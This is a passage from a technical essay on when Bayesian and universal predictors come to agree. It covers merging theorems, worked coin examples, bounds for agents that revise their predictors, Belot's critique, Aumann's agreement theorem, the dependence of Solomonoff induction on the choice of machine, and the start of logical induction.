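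2. A is also certain that Z is not zero. The ratio falls to zero only on records that A thought vastly less likely than B did, and A's probability for all of those records together is zero.
3. Bayes' rule implies that dₙ equals B's expectation of |Z − Zₙ|, given the record, divided by 2Zₙ. The top of this fraction shrinks to zero while the bottom approaches a positive number, so dₙ shrinks to zero.

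Once the ratio has settled, further observations can hardly favour one predictor over the other, so their forecasts must be nearly the same.

### Two priors on one coin

Suppose A and B watch tosses of a coin. Both believe it has some fixed chance of heads, but they weight the possible chances differently. A's prior is Beta(1,1), which treats every chance as equally likely and produces Laplace's rule. B's is Beta(9,1), which leans heavily towards heads. After h heads in n tosses, an agent with a Beta(a, b) prior gives heads on the next toss a probability of

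(a + h)/(a + b + n)

B therefore forecasts as A would if A had seen eight extra heads. If exactly half the tosses come up heads, their opinions develop like this:

| Tosses | A's forecast | B's forecast | Largest gap over the whole future | A's probability of the record ÷ B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.536 | 0.29 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.504 | 0.10 | 28 |

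The forecasts converge quickly because eight imaginary heads have little effect among 1,000 real tosses. The gap over the whole future closes more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The ratio from the proof, shown in the last column, levels off at 256/9, or about 28.4. The evidence therefore ends up favouring A's prior over B's by that factor, and later tosses barely change it.

Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover this coin if its true chance of heads is exactly 0.5, because both agents, like B in the earlier rain example, give probability zero to a long-run share of exactly one half. The formula still shows directly that the two forecasts converge, and QuantEcon uses a separate result, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, for predictions about the whole future. A and B end up agreeing with each other about every future event, but the largest gap between either agent's probabilities and those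 of the true process stays at 1 forever, because neither agent gives the exact value 0.5 any weight.

The theorem also gives no limit on how long convergence takes. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic with a Beta(1,8) prior and an optimist with a Beta(8,1) prior on 80 coins drawn from the sceptic's prior. The average gap between their forecasts of the whole future was 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. The gap closed most slowly for coins that came up heads fewer than four times in a thousand, because the optimist had given such coins almost no weight. Evidence can also widen a disagreement temporarily. In one QuantEcon example with five possible cases, a first clue raises the expected gap from 0.200 to 0.233, and a second removes it.

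### Agents that never move

In QuantEcon's example of failure to converge, one agent is certain the chance of heads is 0.30 and another is certain it is 0.75. Neither considers any other value possible, so they still forecast 0.30 and 0.75 after a million tosses. The gap between their forecasts for the whole future is 1, because each is certain of a long-run share of heads that the other considers impossible.

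Certainty can prevent full agreement even when the forecasts approach each other. Suppose A gives every toss a 0.5 chance of heads, B gives the m-th toss a chance of 0.5 + 0.4/√m, and neither learns from the results. By the 10,000th toss they differ by 0.004, and the difference keeps shrinking. But a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948 implies that the gap over the whole future stays at 1, because the squares of the differences add up to infinity. A long enough run of further tosses would still reveal which agent was right. If B's formula were 0.5 + 0.4/m instead, the squares would have a finite sum and the agents' forecasts of the whole future would merge.

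### Agreement on the next observation

Kalai and Lehrer (1992; journal version 1994, *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*) studied weak merging, which requires agreement only about the near future. Absolute continuity guarantees weak merging, because the Blackwell–Dubins theorem covers near-future events such as tomorrow's weather. The √m example shows that weak merging can also occur without absolute continuity.

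Kalai and Lehrer studied repeated games, in which each player forecasts what the others will do. They showed that rational players eventually play approximately a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone, if the players' beliefs do not rule out the way they will actually play. Lehrer and Smorodinsky, in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, loosened the requirement further by ignoring disagreements on days that become increasingly rare.

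### Which records bring agreement

The classical theorems show that merging happens with probability 1, but it can still fail on exceptional records, which the theorems don't identify. *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2026) identifies them for agents whose predictions a computer could calculate. Its results cover sequences of 0s and 1s, and predictors that give every finite string a positive probability.

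Their answer uses a definition of randomness by the logician Per Martin-Löf. Relative to a given predictor, a test for non-randomness is a list of ever-smaller sets of sequences, the n-th of which has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. A single program must be able to list, for each n, the opening strings that place a sequence in the n-th set. A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every set. A sequence that fails no such test is Martin-Löf random, which means that it obeys every statistical law the predictor implies and a program can check. For a fair coin, a sequence with 60% heads in the long run would fail.

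The result also needs a measure of how far apart two forecasts are. An agent's logarithmic loss on a day is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the extra loss that A expects B to suffer on the next observation, by A's own probabilities. If A gives rain a probability p and B gives it q, the divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and the square of the difference p − q is never more than half of it.

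Suppose A's predictor is computable, and consider every computable B whose total extra loss, as A expects it, stays below some finite limit however long the record grows. This condition is stricter than absolute continuity. Huttegger and colleagues prove that a sequence is Martin-Löf random for A exactly when the daily divergences between A and each such B have a finite sum along it. The daily divergence must then approach zero, so the forecasts merge. A parallel result holds for Schnorr randomness, which is less demanding, if the limit on expected extra loss is also computable.

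For example, A believes that a coin is fair. B gives a probability of 1/2 to the same hypothesis and 1/2 to strict alternation, 010101…. A expects B to lose at most ln 2 (one bit) in total, so B meets the condition. On a typical sequence of fair tosses, the first break in the pattern eliminates the alternation hypothesis, and B then forecasts exactly as A does. On the sequence 010101…, B gives the next digit a probability of over 0.999 after ten digits, while A stays at 0.5. This disagreement is consistent with the theorem because A gave that infinite sequence probability zero, but A has no way to correct itself if the sequence occurs.

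An agent cannot tell from a finite record whether the whole sequence will be random in this sense, but it might still hope to calculate how long merging will take. *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth* (Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando, 2024) addresses the related question of how quickly one agent's opinions approach the truth, and identifies cases in which a computable rate exists.

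### When agents rewrite their predictors

These theorems assume that each agent keeps one predictor forever. The following extension to a chain of successors does not come from a published source, though each step is elementary.

Let P₀ be A's original predictor and Pₖ the one A installs at its k-th revision. Suppose that at each revision, the successor gives every possible future at least a fraction cₖ of the probability its predecessor gave it:

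Pₖ(future | record) ≥ cₖ × Pₖ₋₁(future | record)

Let R be the predictor we get by following the chain, using P₀ until the first revision, P₁ until the second, and so on. If A revises itself on days 100 and 400, then from day 400 onwards P₂ gives the actual weather at least c₂ times the probability P₁ would have given it. From day 100 onwards, P₁ in turn gives at least c₁ times what P₀ would have given. After m revisions, therefore,

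R(record) ≥ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ × P₀(record)

An agent's daily logarithmic losses add up to −ln of the probability it gave the whole record. Taking −ln of both sides gives

total loss of the chain ≤ total loss of P₀ + (−ln c₁) + (−ln c₂) + … + (−ln cₘ)

So the chain behaves like a single learner, and rewriting adds at most the sum of −ln cₖ to its loss. If the new methods are better than the old ones, its loss will be lower than P₀'s would have been.

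To guarantee that every future keeps at least a fraction c of its old probability, A can build a successor that mixes the old predictor, with weight c, and a new hypothesis, with weight 1 − c. When A added ten-day cycles to its 4:1 odds on "wet" and "dry", making them 4:1:x, c was 5/(5 + x), which is one half for x = 5 and about 0.99 for x = 0.05.

What happens in the long run depends on how quickly the fractions approach 1:

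| Fraction kept at the k-th revision | Product after 1,000 revisions | Greatest possible extra loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| 1 − 1/(k + 1) | 1/1,001 | about 10 bits |
| 1 − 1/(k + 1)² | just over 1/2 | just under 1 bit |

With c = 1/2 every time, A can lose up to one bit at each revision, so the bound on its total loss grows without limit. The same happens in the middle row, because the product of the fractions can shrink to zero even when the fractions approach 1. In the last row the product never falls below one half, so A loses at most one bit in total, even over infinitely many revisions.

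The timing of revisions also matters. If A keeps only half each time but revises itself on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it loses at most about 10 bits in the first 1,000 days. Its average extra loss per day goes to zero, so its forecasts stay close to those of a good P₀ on most days, though not necessarily on every late day.

Some revisions keep no fixed positive fraction of the old probability. Suppose A starts with the uniform prior and installs a successor that is certain of a 30% chance of rain. As a run of rainy days gets longer, the share of its old probability that the successor gives it shrinks toward zero. Even rounding a hypothesis from 70% to 69% and discarding the original breaks the condition, because the small shortfall on each rainy day compounds. But A can safely discard a method if another part of the mixture gives every future almost as much probability.

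For A's and B's chains to agree, their original predictors must also give the true process enough weight. Suppose A's P₀ gives every record at least a fraction w of its true probability, and the product of A's cₖ never falls below C on any record. A's chain then gives every record at least wC times its true probability. The true process is therefore absolutely continuous with respect to R, and by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem R's forecasts merge with the true probabilities. If B meets the same conditions with its own w and C, its forecasts also merge with the true probabilities, and therefore with A's forecasts. This holds even if the two agents revise themselves on different days and add different hypotheses.

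With w = 1/100 and C = 1/2, A's expected total loss exceeds that of the true process by at most ln 200, or about 5.3. Since the squared error is at most half the divergence, the expected sum of A's squared errors over all time is at most 2.65. Each day on which A's forecast is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that sum, so the expected number of such days is below 265. If B has the same w and C, the expected number of days on which their forecasts differ by more than 0.2 is below 530. If the true process and the whole chain are computable, Huttegger and colleagues' result also applies, and the forecasts merge on every record that is Martin-Löf random for the true process.

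The crucial assumption is that the agent gives every record at least a fixed positive fraction w of its true probability. An agent that considers finitely many processes, one of them true, meets this assumption. So does a universal predictor if the true process is computable, because it gives some weight to every computable process. The uniform prior on a coin has no fixed w, but it gives any record of n tosses at least 1/(n + 1) of its true probability, so its extra loss after 1,000 tosses is at most about 10 bits. An agent that uses only the reversed Laplace rule gives a long run of sunrises almost no probability, and no schedule of small revisions will make up for that.

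### Belot's objection

The probability of 1 in the Blackwell–Dubins theorem is the probability that the agent itself assigns. In *Bayesian Orgulity*, Belot (2013) argues that theorems of this kind are an embarrassment to Bayesians, because they show that a Bayesian must be certain of succeeding even at tasks where failure is normal.

Belot's milder example is a coin of unknown bias. Any agent whose prior gives some weight to every range of biases will almost certainly converge on the true one, so confidence is justified. But suppose the agent must decide whether an endless sequence of 0s and 1s encodes a rational number, which it does only if the digits eventually repeat. One can show an open-minded agent a repeating stretch until it is nearly sure that the number is rational, then an irregular stretch until it is nearly sure of the opposite, and so on forever. Belot proves that such an agent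 fails on typical sequences, even though it assigns probability zero to its own failure.

"Typical" is defined here through a game in which two players take turns adding a string of digits to a sequence. A set of sequences is negligible if the second player can always steer the result out of it, whatever the first player does. The sequences on which the agent succeeds are negligible in this sense, even though the agent's own prior gives them probability one. Belot remarks that every prior gives probability zero to some set that is overwhelmingly large in his sense, and so contains a strong bias that evidence can't remove.

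Simon Huttegger replies in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015) that most of the worry disappears if we take the theorems to be about an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Real agents never see an infinite sequence, and nobody can observe one failing in the limit.

Adam Elga's reply drops countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose A and B see a 1 every day. A gives "always 1" a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.9. Both spread the rest evenly over "the 1s stop on day t", for every t, so each particular day gets probability zero. These probabilities are coherent without countable additivity. A finite run of 1s eliminates none of the spread-out probability, so A stays at 0.5 and B at 0.9 forever. Their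 probabilities don't merge even though neither has ruled out anything the other thinks possible, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem depends on countable additivity.

These humble agents still agree about the near future. Each is certain that the next 1,000 digits will be 1s, because it assigns probability zero to the 1s stopping on any of those particular days. Pomatto and Sandroni (2017) prove a more general result in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*. Any coherent agent, with or without countable additivity, must be confident that enough patterned data will make the past a nearly infallible guide to a bounded future. They also show that countable additivity is exactly what an agent needs to be confident that it can both tell whether the data follow a law and identify which law.

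Belot's later paper *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) sharpens the difficulty by considering forecasters that see data from an unknown process and must learn the true probability of the next digit. For every computable method, the computable processes on which it succeeds are negligible in a computational version of his sense, even if we ignore errors on increasingly rare days. Belot also quotes Hilary Putnam's argument that for every learning machine, one can build another that learns every pattern the first can learn and one more. An agent that kept switching to such a machine would never reach a final one. Non-Bayesians also face problems. In *Objectivity and Bias*, Belot argues that two rival views of rational belief run into their own trouble when no method can guarantee success.

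Huttegger's and Elga's replies make a Bayesian's confidence in converging on the truth seem less arrogant, but that confidence still isn't evidence of success. If A checks a proposed successor by asking whether it will converge on the truth, the answer will be "with probability 1" for A's own prior and for many bad ones. The bound on rewriting is better supported because it doesn't rely on this confidence. It explicitly assumes that the original predictor gives the true process some weight, and Belot's counting results show how strong this assumption is.

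### Evidence that an agent never collects

So far, A and B have read the same record regardless of their actions. But an agent that acts on its beliefs partly chooses what it will observe. Suppose each program earns 50 cents a day with its present sensor and could switch to a new radar, which will either double its income or burn out its electronics and end its income permanently. A gives burnout a probability of 90%, so it expects 10 cents a day from switching and keeps the old sensor. B gives it 10%, expects 90 cents and switches. If the radar works, B learns this within a day, while A keeps its 90% estimate indefinitely because nothing in its own record bears on the question.

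A gave the truth a weight of 10%, which would have been enough for it to learn the truth if it had used the radar. Its forecasts of what it will see may be perfect. It is wrong only about what would happen if it used the radar, and self-revision won't correct this because A expects any successor that tries the radar to earn less. A would change its mind if it could read B's record and thought the two radars were alike.

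In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed how to construct a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy. An agent with this prior has a universal predictor, which gives weight to every computable environment, but it believes that departing from the policy will very probably lead to zero reward forever. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than some small minimum reward from it. Two such agents with different dogmatic priors could behave differently forever.

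### The same prior with different evidence

QuantEcon contrasts Blackwell and Dubins' agents, who have different priors and the same information, with those in Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem, who have the same prior and different information. Aumann proved that if two such agents' probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both agents know the two probabilities, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

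Suppose a storm will take one of four tracks, which A and B initially consider equally likely. The harbour will flood only on tracks 1 and 4. A's instrument shows only whether the storm is on track 1 or 2 rather than 3 or 4, and B's shows only whether it is on track 4. The storm is on track 1. A has ruled out tracks 3 and 4, so it gives flooding a probability of 1/2, while B has ruled out only track 4 and gives it 1/3.

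When A announces 1/2, B learns nothing, because A would have announced the same number on any track. B then announces 1/3, so A learns that the track isn't 4. If A had seen "3 or 4", it would now be sure of track 3 and would lower its forecast to zero. A instead repeats 1/2, so B can infer that A saw "1 or 2" and also moves to 1/2. They now agree, although neither has told the other what its instrument showed.

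The proof works by averaging. The agents' common knowledge limits the possibilities to a set, which A's instrument divides into groups. A's probability is the same in every group, so it equals the average over the whole set. B's probability equals the average over the set for the same reason. Because the agents share a prior, the two averages are the same, and so are their probabilities.

The theorem fails without a shared prior. Suppose B had started out thinking track 1 twice as likely as each of the others. After the same conversation, B would know that the track is 1 or 2, but would give flooding a probability of 2/3 while A stayed at 1/2. Even if each knew the other's prior, code and evidence completely, neither would have a reason to change its forecast.

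Two copies of one program with separate sensors start with a common prior, so the theorem applies to them at first. Self-revision can change their priors. If one copy adds the ten-day cycle at odds of 4:1:1 and the other at 4:1:3, they no longer have a common prior and may still disagree after talking. Weather records that they both read can make their forecasts converge anyway, provided their later revisions preserve enough of what they started with.

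## Universal predictors and the choice of programming language

The bound on a chain of rewrites assumed that A's first predictor gave the true process some weight. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described a predictor that gives weight to every process a computer could simulate, so an agent that starts with it doesn't have to guess which of those processes it faces. But the weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. A and B could both adopt Solomonoff's predictor and still start with very different forecasts because they chose different languages.

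### Weighting programs by length

A universal machine is a computer that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Suppose we toss a fair coin to produce its input bits, and the machine prints 0s and 1s as it reads them. Solomonoff's predictor gives a record the probability that the machine's output begins with that record. The tosses produce a particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each added bit halves the probability. Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that a record therefore gains probability both from having short programs and from having many of them. In his toy example, a two-line loop prints 0s forever, while a program that prints ten 0s and then switches to 1s also needs a counter.

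Another definition mixes predictors instead of programs:

M(x) = sum over all ν of 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(x)

Here x is a record, and ν ranges over every predictor whose probabilities some program can approach from below. K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. According to *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011), the two definitions are equivalent up to a constant factor.

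Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 coming next may add up to less than 1. One can rescale them, or treat the shortfall as the probability that the record ends there. No program can compute the mixture exactly, so the agents in this section are idealized.

### Why two universal predictors come to agree

None of the terms in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them. If the true process is μ, then

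M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

for every record x. In the usual terminology, M dominates μ. This is the condition from the previous section with w = 2^(−K(μ)), so the mixture's expected extra logarithmic loss over all time is at most −ln w, or K(μ) × ln 2. The squared error of a forecast is never more than half the divergence, which gives Solomonoff's bound:

expected total squared error ≤ ½ × ln 2 × K(μ) ≈ 0.347 × K(μ)

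For a process with a 100-bit program, the total is at most 34.7, however long the record grows. The expected number of days on which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is below 3,470, by the same count as in the previous section. The total is also unlikely to be much larger than its expected value. Hutter and Muchnik (2007), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, prove this for a related measure of error, the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The chance that its lifetime total exceeds K(μ) × ln 2 by 20 or more is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

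If the expected sum of the squared errors is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1 under μ. So even if A and B use different universal machines, their forecasts for the next day both approach the true probability and therefore each other. Rescaling the mixtures never lowers the probability they assign to a record, so the rescaled mixtures still dominate μ. By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, they also come to agree about the whole future.

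Neth instead argues that the two mixtures dominate each other and therefore merge on all sequences, except perhaps a set to which the mixtures themselves give probability zero. The mixtures do dominate each other before rescaling, because each machine can simulate the other. But Neth applies the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to the rescaled versions without proving that these still dominate each other. The conclusion for data from a computable process doesn't depend on this step.

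Agents that agree on forecasts can still disagree about the underlying models. Evidence never changes the odds between two programs that give every record the same probability, like the two models in the earlier fair-coin example. If the first program is ten bits shorter than the second in A's language and ten bits longer in B's, A will favour the first by 1,024 to 1 and B will favour the second by the same margin, however much weather they observe.

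The process also has to be computable. Belot proves a version of his theorem that covers uncomputable methods, including Solomonoff's. If the data can come from any probability measure, a given method learns the next-day chances for only a negligible set of measures, in Belot's sense of "negligible".

### What the choice of machine leaves open

The number K(μ) in the error bound depends on the machine. Müller shows how large the effect can be in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. Suppose s is the string produced by a million tosses of a fair coin. On an ordinary machine, U_nice, there is almost certainly no short program for s, so s has a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). Another machine, U_bad, prints s and stops if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the remaining bits as U_nice would. U_bad is also universal, since it can run any U_nice program with a 1 in front, but it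 gives s a probability of more than 1/2.

U_bad gives every string except s exactly half the probability that U_nice gives it, which adds one bit of loss. U_bad therefore needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million extra bits to imitate U_bad.

Suppose A and B forecast the weather each day. A uses a mixture defined by an ordinary machine, and B gives probability 1/2 to the weather following s and 1/2 to A's mixture. If the weather follows s, B gives the actual weather a probability of about 0.75 on the first day and over 0.999 by the eleventh, while A stays near 0.5 for most of a million days. If a fair coin determines the weather instead, the weather first departs from s on the second day, on average. After that departure, B's forecasts are identical to A's.

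In general, K(μ) on A's machine exceeds K(μ) on B's by at most the number of bits A's machine needs to imitate B's. A difference of 1,000 bits raises the error bound by ½ × ln 2 × 1,000, or about 347:

| K(μ) in bits | Bound on total squared error | Bound on expected days off by more than 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.7 | about 3,470 |
| 1,100 | 381 | about 38,100 |
| 1,000,100 | 346,608 | about 34.7 million |

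An agent that always forecasts 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 every day, so it would take nearly four years to accumulate a total of 347. These are upper limits, and the actual errors may be much smaller. But the theorem guarantees nothing better, and the difference between two machines can be as large as we like.

The problem can remain at any given date, however long the record. Neth describes "gruesome" machines, on which a string that changes after a certain point has a shorter program than one that never changes. The name comes from "grue", a colour invented by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, which applies to emeralds that are green and already observed or blue and not yet observed. Suppose B gives probability 1/2 to the sun rising exactly 1,000 times and then never again, and 1/2 to A's mixture, which gives 1,000 sunrises in a row a probability of 1/1,000. After 1,000 sunrises, B gives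 a probability of about 99.9% to the sun not rising the next day. If it does rise, B's forecasts become the same as A's. B's total loss is then only one bit more than A's, because its better predictions of the first 1,000 sunrises offset most of its loss on the next one.

Neth sees no principled reason to prefer natural machines to gruesome ones. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes formally identifying natural universal machines as the most important and probably the hardest open problem in the field.

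### Machines that imitate one another at random

Müller tried to solve this problem by giving each universal machine a weight. If mathematics fixed the weights, averaging over all the machines would give a prior that didn't depend on choosing one. His idea was that unnatural machines are hard to imitate, just as U_bad is hard for U_nice to imitate.

He modelled this as a random walk. The walk starts at any universal machine, and a coin toss determines the machine's next input bit. After reading that bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the walk moves to that other machine. For example, U_bad behaves like U_nice after reading a 1. If only one bit leads to a universal machine, the walk takes that bit.

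A stationary distribution gives each machine a probability that stays the same after another step of the walk. Suppose there were only two machines, and U_bad always led to U_nice, while U_nice led to U_bad once in 1,000 steps and otherwise stayed put. The walk would spend 1,000/1,001 of its time at U_nice and 1/1,001 at U_bad, wherever it started. Müller hoped that the walk over all universal machines would single out the natural ones in the same way.

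It doesn't, because the walk can drift away forever. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0s, it becomes a fixed reference machine, which makes Mᵢ universal. Otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁, a slightly altered copy of itself. Each machine in the chain is different, since with no input Mᵢ prints i − 1 ones. The chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁, 1/4 at M₂, 1/8 at M₃ and so on, so the chance of never leaving is

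1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.289

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has at least a 28.8% chance of never returning. Every universal machine can reach M₁, so the same problem arises from any starting point. The probability of finding the walk at any particular machine falls to zero over time, so the chain, which Müller compares to a computer virus, has no stationary distribution.

He gives a second proof that also counts against other approaches. Applying any computable one-to-one renaming of strings, such as exchanging all the 0s and 1s, to the output of every machine doesn't change which machine imitates which. A stationary distribution over all the machines would therefore have to give a string and its renamed version the same probability. But renamings can turn any string into infinitely many others. Infinitely many strings can't have the same positive probability, because the total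 would exceed 1, so every string would have probability zero.

Müller shows that a stationary distribution can exist if we consider only some of the machines. The construction starts with a short "reset word", say 101, and a universal machine U that can imitate every other machine using instructions that do not contain 101. It modifies every machine so that whenever 101 appears in the input, the machine ignores everything up to the last 101 and runs the rest as U would. It then keeps only the modified machines that can imitate all the others. Infinitely many machines remain, but from any of them the walk has at least a 1/8 chance of resetting to the modified version of U within three steps. This prevents the walk from drifting away, so it has a stationary distribution, in which the modified version of U has probability at least 1/8.

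Two walks over the same restricted set approach the same distribution, whichever machines they start from. If A and B both averaged over that distribution, they would have the same prior. But they would first have to agree on the reset word and on U, because different choices give different distributions. Renaming the outputs of a suitable set produces another suitable set, so no set is mathematically the natural choice.

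The distribution may not penalize unnatural machines much either. Müller proves that if machine D can imitate machine C with k bits of instructions, then D's stationary probability is at most 2ᵏ times C's. For a pair like U_bad and U_nice, where k = 1, this guarantees only that the bad machine is at most twice as likely as the nice one.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail, because renaming always leaves an ambiguity about how strings describe the world. His theorems prove this for the random walk, and he argues for the wider claim from the same symmetry. A and B could break the symmetry by convention, for instance by both recording rain as 1 and using the same published programming language, but their agreement would then come from the convention.

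### How deliberate revision differs

In Müller's random walk, as in repeated self-revision, each machine turns into a successor, which then turns into another. But coin flips determine the successor, regardless of evidence or the current machine's forecasts. Even when a stationary distribution exists, the walk never settles on one machine, and the distribution describes only how often it visits each. An agent that revises itself deliberately judges candidate successors by its current probabilities. If it can work out their forecasts and uses a strictly proper score, it will reject any candidate whose forecasts differ from its own, so self-revision will leave its forecasts unchanged.

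An agent might still change machines for other reasons, such as speed. Suppose A switches from machine U to machine V and recomputes its forecasts from the complete record. Let a be the number of bits V needs to imitate U, and b the number U needs to imitate V. Then V assigns the record followed by any particular future at least 2⁻ᵃ times the probability U assigned it, and assigns the record alone at most 2ᵇ times the probability U assigned it. Dividing the first bound by the second shows that each future's probability given the record is at least 2^(−(a + b)) times what it was under U. By the earlier bound on chains, the switch adds at most a + b bits to A's loss.

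A finite number of switches therefore adds only a finite amount to A's total prediction error, and A's forecasts will still approach B's on data from a computable process. Endless switching can prevent this. Suppose that every evening, A installs a new universal machine that gives probability 1/2 to the sun having risen for the last time. If A kept any one of these machines, its forecasts would improve after the next sunrise. But A replaces it that evening with another that gives the same probability to the sun not rising the following day, so A's forecasts stay just as poor however many sunrises it has observed.

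An agent that compared expected scores would reject the second of these machines, because after the first failed prediction it would no longer forecast an immediate end to sunrises. An agent that checked only whether its successor was universal would accept all of them. Solomonoff's guarantee applies to an agent that keeps one universal predictor, but it may not hold for an agent that repeatedly replaces one universal predictor with another.

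### Random records on which universal predictors fail

Even an agent that never changes its machine can fail to converge on particular records, because the error bound guarantees convergence only with probability 1. The exceptions include non-random records, such as an all-heads record from a fair coin, but Hutter and Muchnik show that some are Martin-Löf random.

Their construction starts with a universal predictor M and builds a record digit by digit. The n-th digit is 0 if M assigns a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ to the record so far followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. M then never assigns the record more probability than a fair coin would, so the record is Martin-Löf random for a fair coin.

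All infinite sequences can be ordered alphabetically, with 0 before 1. A program can approach the constructed record through a series of sequences that never moves backwards in this order. Hutter and Muchnik use this to define a predictor ν that spreads its probability evenly over the sequences before the record and gives none to those after it. Wherever the record has a 0, changing it to a 1 would produce a later sequence, so ν gives the 0 a probability of 1.

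A mixture of 8/9 ν and 1/9 M is universal because it contains M. But wherever the record has a 0 followed by a 1, the mixture gives the 0 a probability of at least 2/3, although the true chance is 1/2. The share of days on which this happens does not shrink to zero. The error bound still holds because the coin has probability zero of producing this exact record.

Neth notes that universal predictors, like Bayesian predictors generally, need not agree on every sequence. Huttegger and colleagues show that forecasts merge on every Martin-Löf random sequence, but their result concerns computable predictors, and universal predictors are not computable.

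Hutter and Muchnik left open whether a better universal predictor would avoid such failures. Saarinen's master's thesis, *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (2025), describes a later theorem that rules this out by showing that every universal mixture fails to converge on some random record of fair-coin tosses. Saarinen also shows that both kinds of failure occur with other computable processes, provided that the chance of each digit always stays above some fixed positive minimum.

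Giving up strict universality does help. Hutter and Muchnik construct a mixture W whose forecasts approach the true probabilities on every record that is Martin-Löf random for a computable process. W still gives weight to every computable process, but it leaves out many of the predictors in Solomonoff's mixture whose probabilities add up to less than 1. It therefore does not dominate all of them, and there is no fixed limit on how much more it can lose than they do.

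## Logical induction: where two reasoners must agree and where they need not

No program can compute Solomonoff's predictor exactly, and a standard Bayesian is assumed to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. A real program has to give probabilities to statements it hasn't yet had the computing time to check. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computable way to do this. Two programs that use it must agree about a lot of mathematics, often long before either has a proof, but they can disagree forever about other questions.

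### Uncertainty that thought alone could settle

A perfect Bayesian has to be as sure of the 87,653rd digit of π as that 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. Some later writers let a reasoner give a mathematical truth a lower probability until someone proves it, but that leaves open what the probability should be until then.

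### Prices, traders and exploitation

The framework starts with a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.

As this process runs, the reasoner sets a daily price between $0 and $1 for every sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a probability of 75%. The reasoner must buy or sell any number of shares at these prices.

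A trader is a strategy for betting against the reasoner. Each day it places orders based on all the prices so far, including that day's. For example, a trader might compare the prices of a sentence φ and "not not φ". If a share in φ costs 40 cents and a share in "not not φ" costs 50, the trader buys a tenth of a share in φ and sells a tenth of a share in "not not φ". It makes one cent whether or not φ is true, and the strategy doesn't depend on what φ means.

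A trader must be efficient, meaning the time it needs to compute its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, so it can't switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

To judge whether a trader is winning, we need to value its shares in sentences that nobody has settled yet. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it agrees with everything the deductive process has listed by then and respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower limit but no upper limit.

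Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and the proof appears on day 1,000. A trader that buys one share a day can lose at most about $500 before then. From then on, every share it holds is worth $1 in every plausible world, and its profit grows by 50 cents a day forever.

Traders can also profit from sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose the axioms prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5. Once the process lists "φ or ψ", at least one set of shares pays out in every plausible world, so the package is worth at least $10.

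A logical inductor over a deductive process is a market that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that such a trader may win money from it but not an unlimited amount. This weakens an older test of rationality, which forbids beliefs that would let a bookmaker guarantee a profit. No limited reasoner can pass the older test, because a bookmaker who knows one more theorem can always win something.

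### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process by constructing one from three parts.

The first part, the market maker, sets prices against a single trader whose strategy it is given. Consider a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy and lowers it by the number it would sell, keeping the price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a list of prices that this rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the trader places no orders, except perhaps to buy at $1 or sell at $0, which can't make a profit. A program can find such prices only approximately, so the trader can gain up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which adds up to less than $1 over all time.

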